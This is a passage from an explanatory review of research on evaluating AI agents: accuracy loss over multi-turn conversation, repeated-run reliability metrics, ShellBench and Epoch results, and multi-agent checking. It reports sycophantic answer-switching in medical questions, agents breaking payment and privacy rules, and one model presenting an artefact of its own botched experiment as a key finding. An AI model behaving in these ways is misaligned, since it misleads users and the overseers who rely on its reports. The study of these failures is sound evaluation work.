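The role also made replies shorter, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy. These models work through problems in the reply itself, and in dialogue they often state the answer first and justify it afterwards, as Qwen3 30B did with its answer of £330. Adding an instruction to write at most two short sentences lowered scores only slightly, because the replies were already brief.

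Asking the models to think more helped some of them but left a large gap, and it didn't make their replies any longer. With this instruction, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on the sunset task fell from 81 to 26 per cent. Kartáč and colleagues mention reasoning models as another remedy but did not test them, because they consider them too slow and expensive for live customer service. A developer could also send the calculation to the model as a standalone question and put the result back into the conversation. That would recreate the condition in which the models did best, but the experiment didn't test this approach.

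### Answer options that arrive one at a time

In the travel problems, the user only asks questions. Users also make suggestions, and a model may abandon a correct answer when it hears one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong answer and asks whether it wants to stick or switch. This continues until it switches or the wrong answers run out. The score after *T* turns is:

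*C*ₜ = questions with the right answer at every turn up to *T* / all questions

A single switch therefore counts as a failure, even if the model would have changed back later.

Although each choice in the sequence is between only two options, a model that always ranked the options in the same order would get the same score as on the original question, because the answer it ranks first among four also ranks above each of the other three. Any difference in score must come from the presentation or from random errors, which the sequence gives the model more opportunities to make.

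The 17 models answered questions from a US licensing exam (MedQA), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and difficult published cases (JAMA Clinical Challenges). On MedQA and the JAMA cases, 14 models scored lower when they received the options in sequence than when they received them all at once, and on MedMCQA 16 did. Guo and colleagues call this loss the "conversation tax".

| Model | MedQA, all at once | MedQA, one at a time | JAMA, all at once | JAMA, one at a time |
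|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 60.7 | 12.8 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 38.9 |

The averages exaggerate the problem. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 all scored about 6 per cent on MedQA and 13 per cent on the other two sets. A model guessing between two options at each turn would be right four times in a row 6.25 per cent of the time and three times in a row 12.5 per cent of the time, so these models seem to have been choosing at random. The cause looks more like a problem with the prompt or the answer format than models abandoning medical knowledge in response to a suggestion. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA falls from 16.4 points to 7.6. Eleven of the other 14 models still lost accuracy, but GPT-5.2,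 the newest of them, lost less than a point, which could easily be chance on 400 questions.

Guo and colleagues examined only one possible remedy, which was model size. Larger models were not reliably better at keeping a correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the JAMA cases fell more than the 8B version's did, though it started higher.

### Good switches and bad switches

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits. The usual explanation is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, which can also inflate satisfaction scores. Guo and colleagues suspect this cause but did not test it. They don't even claim in their prompt that the new answer is right. A model might still treat the question as a hint that it has made a mistake. This would often be a sensible inference, because people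 seldom ask someone to reconsider an answer they are happy with.

A model that never changed its answer would be no use either. Suppose the agent with the faulty clock tells Ines that she bought her ticket 26 hours ago, and she correctly replies that it was only 21. The agent should change its answer. If another customer bought a ticket 30 hours ago and also claims it was 21, the agent should keep its answer. It can't tell which customer is right from how hard they push, so it has to check the purchase time and the clock again.

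Evaluators therefore need to count good and bad switches separately. Guo and colleagues did this by first offering a wrong answer alongside "none of the above". When the model correctly chose "none of the above", the next message offered either the right answer or another wrong one. Applied to 100 conversations of each kind, GPT-4o's rates on the JAMA cases give:

| | GPT-4o switches | GPT-4o keeps "none of the above" |
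|---|---|---|
| The suggestion is right | 94 good switches | 6 missed corrections |
| The suggestion is wrong | 53 bad switches | 47 correct refusals |

GPT-4o ends with the right answer in 141 of the 200 conversations, or about 71 per cent. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Switches to a right suggestion | Switches to a wrong suggestion | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
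| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.4% | 59.7% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.2% | 47.2% | 50% |
| A model that never switches | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A model that always switches | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Judged only by the first column of results, Llama looks slightly better than GPT-5.2. The last column depends on how often users' suggestions are right, which is half the time here. If only one suggestion in ten were right, GPT-5.2 would end with the right answer 81 per cent of the time, while a model that never switched would do so 90 per cent of the time. An airline should estimate from its own conversations how often customers' objections are correct before deciding how readily its agent should accept them.

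Models also stuck with "none of the above" less often than with a particular answer. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 kept the right diagnosis to the end on 76.2 per cent of questions but kept "none of the above" on only 49.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues report that abstention falls by about 32 points on MedQA when the options arrive one at a time. That figure is doubtful, because the one-shot scores in their abstention table are identical to the accuracy scores for the ordinary questions.

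### After the user changes a request

Suppose Ines asks for Saturday, then switches to Sunday, and a few messages later the agent searches for Saturday seats. No one has pressed the agent to change its answer, and both days are still in the conversation. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked inside eight open models to see what happens to the old request.

Their main tool is masking, which prevents the model from reading a chosen phrase when it writes later text. They built 214 pairs of conversations in which the same value appears in the same place, and only the final message determines whether it still applies. They measured how strongly the model favoured that value over its replacement:

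support = log P(first value) − log P(second value)

Masking the first value reduced its support by 14.7 on average when it still applied and by 6.3 when the user had withdrawn it, so withdrawing a value does reduce its effect on the models. Some drop is expected even after a withdrawal, because masking removes the only mention of the value. The 6.3 alone therefore doesn't prove that the model is making a mistake.

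Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. But four turns later, half of them depended more on the old mention, and the other half showed no clear difference.

Dokme and Heck then went back to conversations in which a model had searched for something the user no longer wanted. Masking the old value corrected 17 of 28 such errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Masking unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 per cent. This is good evidence that the old request caused many of the errors, but a real product couldn't use the method because it requires knowing in advance which phrase is out of date.

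They also compared remedies that a product could use, in simulated conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. Each method handled 1,000 tasks with each of five models:

| Method | Searches with exactly the right terms | Correct searches left intact | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 100% | 27.2% |
| Model writes out the current requirements first | 35.3% | 50.3% | 32.8% |
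| The same, with ten examples | 39.3% | 52.3% | 36.3% |
| Separate model trained to track requirements | 54.9% | 65.4% | 37.2% |
| Controller that edits the model's search | 62.1% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| Search built from the true requirements | 98.3% | – | 42.3% |

The controller is a small program that uses the model's internal activity to detect which requirements are in force. It takes their latest values from the user's messages and corrects any search that doesn't match them. It almost doubled the share of exact searches and rarely spoiled a correct one. An airline that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, but it can have the model write out the user's requirements before each search. That raised task success by 5.6 points, or 9.1 with examples, but it took about five extra model calls per task and damaged about half of the searches that were already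 correct.

Even when every search used the true requirements, success reached only 42.3 per cent, so most of the failures had causes that these remedies don't address. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may handle changed requests better.

### Interruptions in voice systems

A customer on the phone can change a request while the agent is still speaking. The agent then has to respond to the interruption, remember how much the customer heard, and return to the right place in its procedure. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 428 interruptions in 45 scripted conversations, such as a call to arrange a home inspection after a disaster. It scored 27 configurations of models that accept speech, counting each reasoning setting of a model, such as on or off, as a separate configuration.

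A language model judged each reply against criteria written for that interruption, and the reply passed only if it met them all. The table gives the pass rates for GPT Realtime 2 at its medium setting, which was the best configuration at moving the task forward, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, which had the highest overall pass rate.

| Interruption | What the agent should do | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
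|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant detail or question | Deal with it, then resume | 76% | 75% |
| Impatience | Skip the explanation and move on | 52% | 58% |
| A correction of something the user said earlier | Use the new value and continue | 73% | 63% |
| A change of topic | Deal with it, then return to the task | 76% | 78% |
| "Mm-hm" | Continue from the exact point of the cut | 19% | 68% |
| An objection | Respond with understanding and offer alternatives | 72% | 75% |

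The models differed most in how they handled "mm-hm", the simplest interruption. GPT models passed 7 to 31 per cent of these tests. When they failed, they often restarted the sentence or thanked the user for following along. Gemini 2.5 models passed 62 to 68 per cent, but the newer Gemini 3 models passed only 13 to 32 per cent. A voice product could avoid many of these failures by not stopping when the user says "mm-hm". The results for corrections are less certain because there were only 25 corrections.

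Tang and colleagues also measured task fulfilment, by asking the judge whether each reply did more to advance the task than GPT-4o Audio's reply at the same point. The win rate fell as conversations went on for 24 of the 26 other configurations. The log-odds of winning fell by an average of 0.030 per turn, so a model that starts level with GPT-4o Audio would win about 43 per cent of comparisons ten turns later. On the same calculation, closed models would fall to about 46 per cent and open ones to about 37.

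These are comparisons with another model, so they don't give the share of tasks completed. GPT-4o Audio may also get worse over the conversation, which would hide some of the decline. Later interruptions also come at different stages of the procedure, which may be harder. The benchmark has no uninterrupted version of each conversation, so it can rank models by how well they recover but can't measure how much an interruption lowers accuracy.

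Having a model reason before it replies helps only partly. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rate from 49 to 59 per cent, but it didn't consistently improve the pass rate for recovery across models. It can also add a delay that callers notice.

Tang and colleagues replaced the user's speech with a transcript and kept everything else the same. The six Gemini configurations performed about equally well with speech and transcripts, differing by at most two points. Nine open configurations had win rates about 8 points higher with the transcript, so part of the difficulty for those models is understanding speech.

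### Changing one feature at a time

The transcript test works because only one thing differs between the two versions. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to long conversations. They show an agent six items, such as charts and screenshots, and then add unrelated turns. They save the conversation near the start, at about 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, and after the software has compacted it by replacing older messages with a shorter record. The agent gets the same 200 questions at each point. Half have no answer in the conversation, which exposes an agent that always gives one. Each question starts from a fresh copy of the saved conversation, so no answer can influence the next.

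The agent also has to name its source, because it can guess a correct value without finding the item. Making the agent look up the item first improved its choice of source late in the conversation, at least for models that use tools properly. After compaction, the same requirement made the results worse. Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute this to damaged stored evidence, which more searching can't repair. A remedy that works at one point in a conversation therefore needs testing at others.

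An airline could isolate the effect of conversation on its own agent as follows:

1. Collect 100 cases and give the agent every fact it needs, including the purchase time and the correct present time. Record its accuracy on each as a standalone question. Keep the cases it fails, because discarding them would make any later loss look larger than it is.
2. Write a short conversation for each case that contains the same facts, with correct assistant messages, and save it. Start every run from a fresh copy.
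3. Make pairs of versions that differ in one feature, such as those in the table below. Keep the length the same unless length is the feature under test.
4. Add each feature to the standalone question and also remove it from the full conversation. The two effects can differ, as Claude's did in the travel problems, where adding earlier turns cost far more than removing them gained.
5. Use the same grader throughout.
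6. Test any repair on all the versions, and count the correct answers that it breaks as well as the wrong ones that it fixes.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | All the facts in one message | The same facts over six turns |
| Role | No role | "You are a friendly airline assistant" |
| Objection | Ines correctly says that 21 hours have passed | A customer at 30 hours makes the same claim |
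| Changed request | Ines mentions Saturday as the day of a friend's party, then asks for Sunday | She asks for Saturday, then changes to Sunday |
| Interruption | Ines hears the whole message | She says "mm-hm" halfway through |

In the objection pair, both the purchase time and the correct response differ, so the airline should report the two results separately instead of subtracting one from the other. For the other pairs, the difference between the two results estimates how much that feature lowers accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls only when Ines changes her request, the airline can have the agent restate the current date before it searches, then run the same pair again.

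## Repeated runs and reliability

When the airline compares two versions of a conversation, part of any difference is due to chance. The same agent can move Ines to Saturday on one run and refuse on the next. The model chooses its words partly at random, the simulated Ines phrases her request differently each time, and a tool may time out. Lowering the model's temperature to zero removes only some of this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rest to the servers. For example, the number of other requests arriving at the same moment can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the word it chooses.

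An evaluator who runs each task once can't distinguish a task the agent always fails from one it happened to fail that time. Laban and Hayashi addressed this by comparing good and bad runs of the same instruction. For tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, evaluators more often count the successful runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Programmers use pass@k because they can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an airline can't hold eight conversations with the same customer and keep the best.

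Suppose an evaluator runs a task *n* times and *c* runs succeed. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, but it is too high on average. If an agent completes a task half the time, two runs both succeed a quarter of the time, yet (*c*/2)² averages 0.375. Yao and colleagues give estimates without this bias:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

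C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. If the agent handles Ines's request correctly in three runs out of five, there are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Both runs succeed in three of the ten pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for her task is 0.3. Both fail in one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary completion rate.

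pass^k falls quickly as *k* grows. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a task completes it eight times running only 43 per cent of the time, because 0.9⁸ = 0.43.

Nor can a reader work out pass^k from the average completion rate. These two agents both complete 60 per cent of runs:

| | Always right on 60% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | Right 60% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|
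| Completion rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |

Both agents fail the same number of customers, but the airline would manage them differently. It can find out which kinds of request the first agent can't handle and send those to a person. The second agent might fail on any request, but if the airline can check each result easily, it can have the agent try again until it gets a correct result.

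Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of τ-bench's shop tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time. The share of customers helped is still about 61 per cent, so a pass^8 of 25 per cent doesn't mean that three customers in four left without help.

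### More runs or more tasks

Even a perfectly repeatable agent has an uncertain score, because the tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask. For a completion rate *p* measured on *N* tasks with one run each, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With 165 tasks, the number in τ-bench, a score of 65 per cent has a margin of 7.3 points either way. Repeating the runs reduces this, but only up to a point. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is the sum of two parts: *B*, which reflects how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and *W*, which reflects how much its results vary between runs of the same task. With *n* runs per task, the margin becomes:

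margin = 1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*n*) / *N*)

More runs reduce only the second part. Suppose *B* makes up 60 per cent of the total:

| Test | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 165 tasks, one run each | 165 | 7.3 points |
| 165 tasks, five runs each | 825 | 6.0 points |
| 165 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 5.6 points |
| 825 tasks, one run each | 825 | 3.3 points |

For a precise completion rate, new tasks are therefore a much better use of the same number of runs. The airline still needs to run at least some tasks several times to estimate pass^k. Repetition alone is enough when it only wants to know about these 165 tasks, for example to check whether a repair worked on them.

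The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If 40 of them are small variations on the same refund, the true margin is wider.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate scores, because both agents face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose one agent completes 107 of the 165 tasks and the other completes 99, with one run each:

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
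|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 89 | 18 |
| First agent fails | 10 | 48 |

The first agent leads by 4.8 points. If the agents had done different sets of tasks, the margin of error on that lead would be 10.4 points. On shared tasks, only the 28 on which they disagree matter:

margin = 1.96 × √(18 + 10 − (18 − 10)² / 165) / 165 = 6.2 points

The lead is still smaller than its margin of error, so the airline can't say the first agent is better. It would need about 275 tasks to do so, assuming the agents kept disagreeing at the same rate. If it runs each task several times, it should average each agent's scores on a task before subtracting one agent's average from the other's.

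### Reliability and accuracy from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see whether newer models are more reliable as well as more accurate. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 of the 466 tasks in GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files or several steps of reasoning, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

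Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. It also did the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed 20 per cent of the time, and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. From these results the researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups, a division they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Main results |
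|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for all models, and agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy | Most models coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many did worse after a rewording |
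| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, and is higher for successes than for failures | Newer models' confidence matched their success rate better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The newest models broke rules much less often, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach |

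The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

The researchers found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

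The way they measure consistency suggests another explanation. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, its outcome consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, as does one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. With only five runs, that agent would average 0.2, because chance sometimes makes the split more lopsided than three to two. A model that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0 on that task, even though customers would prefer the improved model. The small models' consistency scores may partly reflect tasks they fail every time.

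Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, which helps in deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised. But their result doesn't mean that customers fare no better in 2026 than in 2024. Outcome consistency must also rise eventually if accuracy keeps improving. An agent with an average completion rate of 90 per cent, for example, must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, however its failures are spread over the tasks.

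The τ-bench trend also depends on only 26 tasks. At a score of 65 per cent, running each task once gives a margin of error of 18 points, and running each five times reduces it only partly. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another harness could give quite different results.

### ShellBench: everyday tasks with messy files

ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, includes repeated runs, newer models and several harnesses. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported results from 53,100 graded runs of 12 models. In December, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 84,600 runs of 19 models. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness, OpenClaw, is one of the five tested, along with Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and Pi.

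The 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a dinner spot for Zainab that evening and reply with a short note that rules out the near-misses and names "the exact files you used" for the budget and timing. The agent gets 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email, it has a private party that night. Another restaurant has a table, but at the wrong branch.

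Code tests grade ten of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol judges the other 90 against a list of criteria, with a median of 7.5 per task. The agent has to meet every criterion, which makes the benchmark hard to pass. If its errors were independent, an agent that met each criterion 94 per cent of the time would pass only about 63 per cent of tasks with seven or eight criteria.

In the dinner task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required files. The user asked for those files, so the grader is right to count the omission, but many people would still have been happy with the dinner. On ShellBench, 77 tasks have at least one criterion of this kind, so a failed attempt often contains a useful answer. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), an article on the November results, reports that omitted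 information contributed to 51 per cent of failures, and that in 87 per cent of those the agent had already collected what it left out.

These are the results for the five highest-scoring models and for Meta's Muse Wonder Full. The average covers all harnesses and three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Average | Worst harness | Best harness | All three attempts | Highest effort |
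|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 48.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 60.0% | 65.3% | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 46.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 44.8% | 56.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 38.1% | 56.0% | 26.0% | 47.8% |

The first three models are effectively tied, so a buyer might reasonably choose GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs an estimated $0.19 per attempt (about $0.31 per completed task), compared with $1.10 (about $1.76) for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fourth on average, but first if every model runs at its highest effort setting.

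Each agent made three attempts at every task under each combination of harness and effort. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 75.1 per cent of these groups of three and every time in 48.8 per cent, so in about 26 per cent of groups it both passed and failed the same task. Across all models, at least one attempt succeeded in 59.9 per cent of groups and all three in 26.5 per cent.

A little over 60 per cent of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's results comes from differences between tasks and settings, which repeated runs cannot reduce. This is close to the split assumed in the earlier table of margins. The ± figure that Koc and colleagues print after each score, such as 65.3 ± 0.6 for GPT-6 Astra in Pi, measures only how much the score varied between the three rounds of attempts. The uncertainty from having only 100 tasks is much larger, at about 7 points either way.

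Some of the inconsistency may come from the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, because it graded each attempt once. If it wrongly fails one of three good attempts, a consistent agent appears inconsistent. Human annotators checked 278 of the judge's decisions on single criteria and agreed with 89.9 per cent, confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models tested, and Koc and colleagues didn't compare whole-task grades with human ones, so it could be biased towards its own work.

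### How much the harness matters

Koc and colleagues compare the effects of changing the model and changing the harness. The best and worst of 18 models typically differed by 47.9 points in the same harness, while the best and worst harnesses for a given model typically differed by 8.3 points. Changing the simulated user moved the agent's score by about as much in Seshadri and colleagues' shop tasks. Judging by the variation between attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of two or three points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses, so most of the 8.3-point difference is probably real.

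The choice of model matters far more when weak models are included, such as GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 18.8 per cent and which few buyers would consider for difficult work. Among the five highest-scoring models, changing the model made a difference of 7.9 points, and changing the harness made a difference of 9.6. Comparing only the top five necessarily narrows the gap between models, but a buyer who has already shortlisted the best models is also choosing from a narrow range.

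No harness was best for every model. Each of the five harnesses had an average score between 42.2 and 44.7 per cent over the 18 models that ran in all of them. But the choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and trailed it by 4.7 points in OpenAI's Codex. A leaderboard that used only one of these two harnesses would have presented its ranking as if it depended only on the models.

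Harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and software all at once, so the scores can't show which of these matters. But the detailed results suggest one cause. In Claude Code, 18.9 per cent of Muse Wonder Full's attempts failed every criterion, which usually means the agent delivered nothing. In Pi, where the model scored 17.9 points higher, none did. Gemini 4 Carbon had the same problem in Pi and Claude Code but hardly ever in Hermes. An engineer who reads the trajectories might be able to fix such a fault without changing the model.

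The records behind the December results don't show how the researchers handled retries and technical errors. The archived results reproduce the printed scores for only 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness.

### Safety checks on everyday tasks

More than half of ShellBench's criteria concern safety, such as whether the agent keeps private details out of a reply. In the November results, agents failed at least one of these checks in 15.7 per cent of attempts, according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026). The rate rose to 17.1 per cent in December because seven models were added to the original twelve, and the new models failed in about 19 per cent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra failed in 9.4 per cent.

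In December, 11.2 per cent of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety check. A test of correctness alone would have passed all of them.

These failures vary greatly in seriousness. In one task, 40 per cent of attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of charges from the wrong month. Such a mistake could cost the user money. In another, 76 per cent failed to plan for a child's school pickup, but an agent could fail that check just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues stress that the count doesn't measure harm.

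The judge's errors make the rate less certain. Annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, which suggests the judge is too strict. But they also rejected 3 of its 84 passes. Passes are far more common than failures, so even a small share of wrong passes could offset the false alarms.

### The newest models at an employer's own work

ShellBench's best score is far below the same model's scores on some tests that look harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer desktop, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task. The best result on *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 practical tasks in the OpenClaw harness, is 67.2 per cent. Ranking these scores means little because the tasks and graders differ, but the scores on all three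 tests of practical work are well below 100 per cent.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks.

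Epoch's earlier round, in October, consisted of 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

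GPT-6 Astra's 65 per cent here and its 62.5 per cent on ShellBench measure different things. Epoch's figure is the average share of criteria met, while ShellBench's is the share of attempts that met all of them. An attempt at the dinner task that missed one of nine criteria would score 89 per cent under Epoch's method and zero under ShellBench's. GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero on Epoch's October tasks under ShellBench's method.

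Epoch's tasks are more open-ended, and failures on them are harder to repair than a missing file name. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about those models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and finding the mistake requires checking how the experiment was set up.

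The lack of any successes is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that could do a fifth of such work to Epoch's standard would still fail all 11 tasks about 9 per cent of the time. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, so the results exclude a task that a model could usually do.

Epoch now partly automates that step. Charts are good candidates for automation because a person can see within seconds whether one is right and ask for another if it isn't, so an occasional failure does little harm. An agent that pays invoices unsupervised needs a high pass^k, because the user may not discover a wrong payment until the money has gone.

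## Systems made of several agents

A company that wants software to pay invoices unsupervised might have a second agent check the first, or divide the job among several. But each extra agent can introduce errors, for example by passing on a wrong fact or misreading a message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to test the whole system over repeated runs instead of testing each agent separately.

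### Common arrangements

Most multi-agent systems use one of these arrangements or a mixture of them:

- Lead agent with helpers: one agent divides the task, gives each helper a part and combines the results. For Ines's request, one helper might apply the fare rules while another looks for Saturday seats.
- Chain of roles: each agent works on the previous agent's output. The first looks up the reservation, the second applies the rules, the third finds a seat and the fourth changes the booking.
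- Peers who debate: several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.
- Separate workers: several agents work without communicating, and a program or another agent combines their answers.

Agents' individual scores don't determine the group's score. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the information. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87 out of 100 on average, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 35. A mixed pair scored 73, well above the midpoint of 61.

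Using stronger models doesn't always improve a team's performance either. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a team of Anthropic models scored 42 per cent on a web research test when a weaker model led stronger helpers, but 32 per cent when every role had a strong model. The test had at most 100 tasks, so chance may explain part of that difference. Teams of OpenAI and Google models did worse when they mixed weaker and stronger models.

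### How errors pass along a chain

Suppose each agent in the airline's four-step chain does its own step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and no agent repairs an earlier mistake. If the errors are independent, the chain gets the whole job right in 0.95⁴ = 81.5 per cent of runs. If the agents tend to fail on the same difficult cases, the success rate is higher and can rise as high as 95 per cent. If their errors never coincide, it is 80 per cent.

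The airline then adds a checker at the end. When the checker rejects a result, the chain starts again, and the customer gets the second result without another check. Let *c* be the chain's success rate, *f* the share of good results that the checker rejects, and *p* the share of bad results that it passes. The share of customers who get a correct result is:

correct = *c*(1 − *f*) + [*cf* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)] × *c*

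The first term covers good results that pass at once. The square brackets contain all the rejected results, good and bad, which get a second attempt. If the checker rejects 5 per cent of good results, its effect depends on how many bad ones it passes:

| Checker | Correct results |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Passes 20% of bad results | 92.8% |
| Passes 70% of bad results | 85.2% |

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the chain failed because its clock is wrong, it will probably fail again, and the checker will miss the error if it reads the same clock. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with agents built on similar models, which can all fail on the same input. A checker is more useful if it looks up the facts independently.

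A single agent can also have a checker. If the agent does the whole job correctly 90 per cent of the time, the better of the two checkers raises its success rate to about 97 per cent. An airline that compared its chain with a checker to a single agent without one would wrongly attribute the checker's improvement to the chain.

### A fair comparison with one agent

A fair test compares a team of agents with a single agent that has the same model, tools, information and computing budget. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) emphasizes equal access to information. If the team retrieves more documents than the single agent, a higher score may come from the documents rather than from how the agents work together.

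Equal budgets are harder to arrange because agents spend tokens reading each other's messages as well as writing their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers one agent could produce for the cost of a debate:

answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of tokens in a single answer that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but in one experiment the debate used about as much compute as 22 separate answers. For a fair comparison, the single agent should therefore get 22 attempts, with a program choosing the most common answer, or an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

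An evaluation can show that a team of agents helps only if it compares the team with a single agent that has at least as large a budget. If a single agent does as well as the team with the same budget or less, that is enough to show that the team doesn't help.

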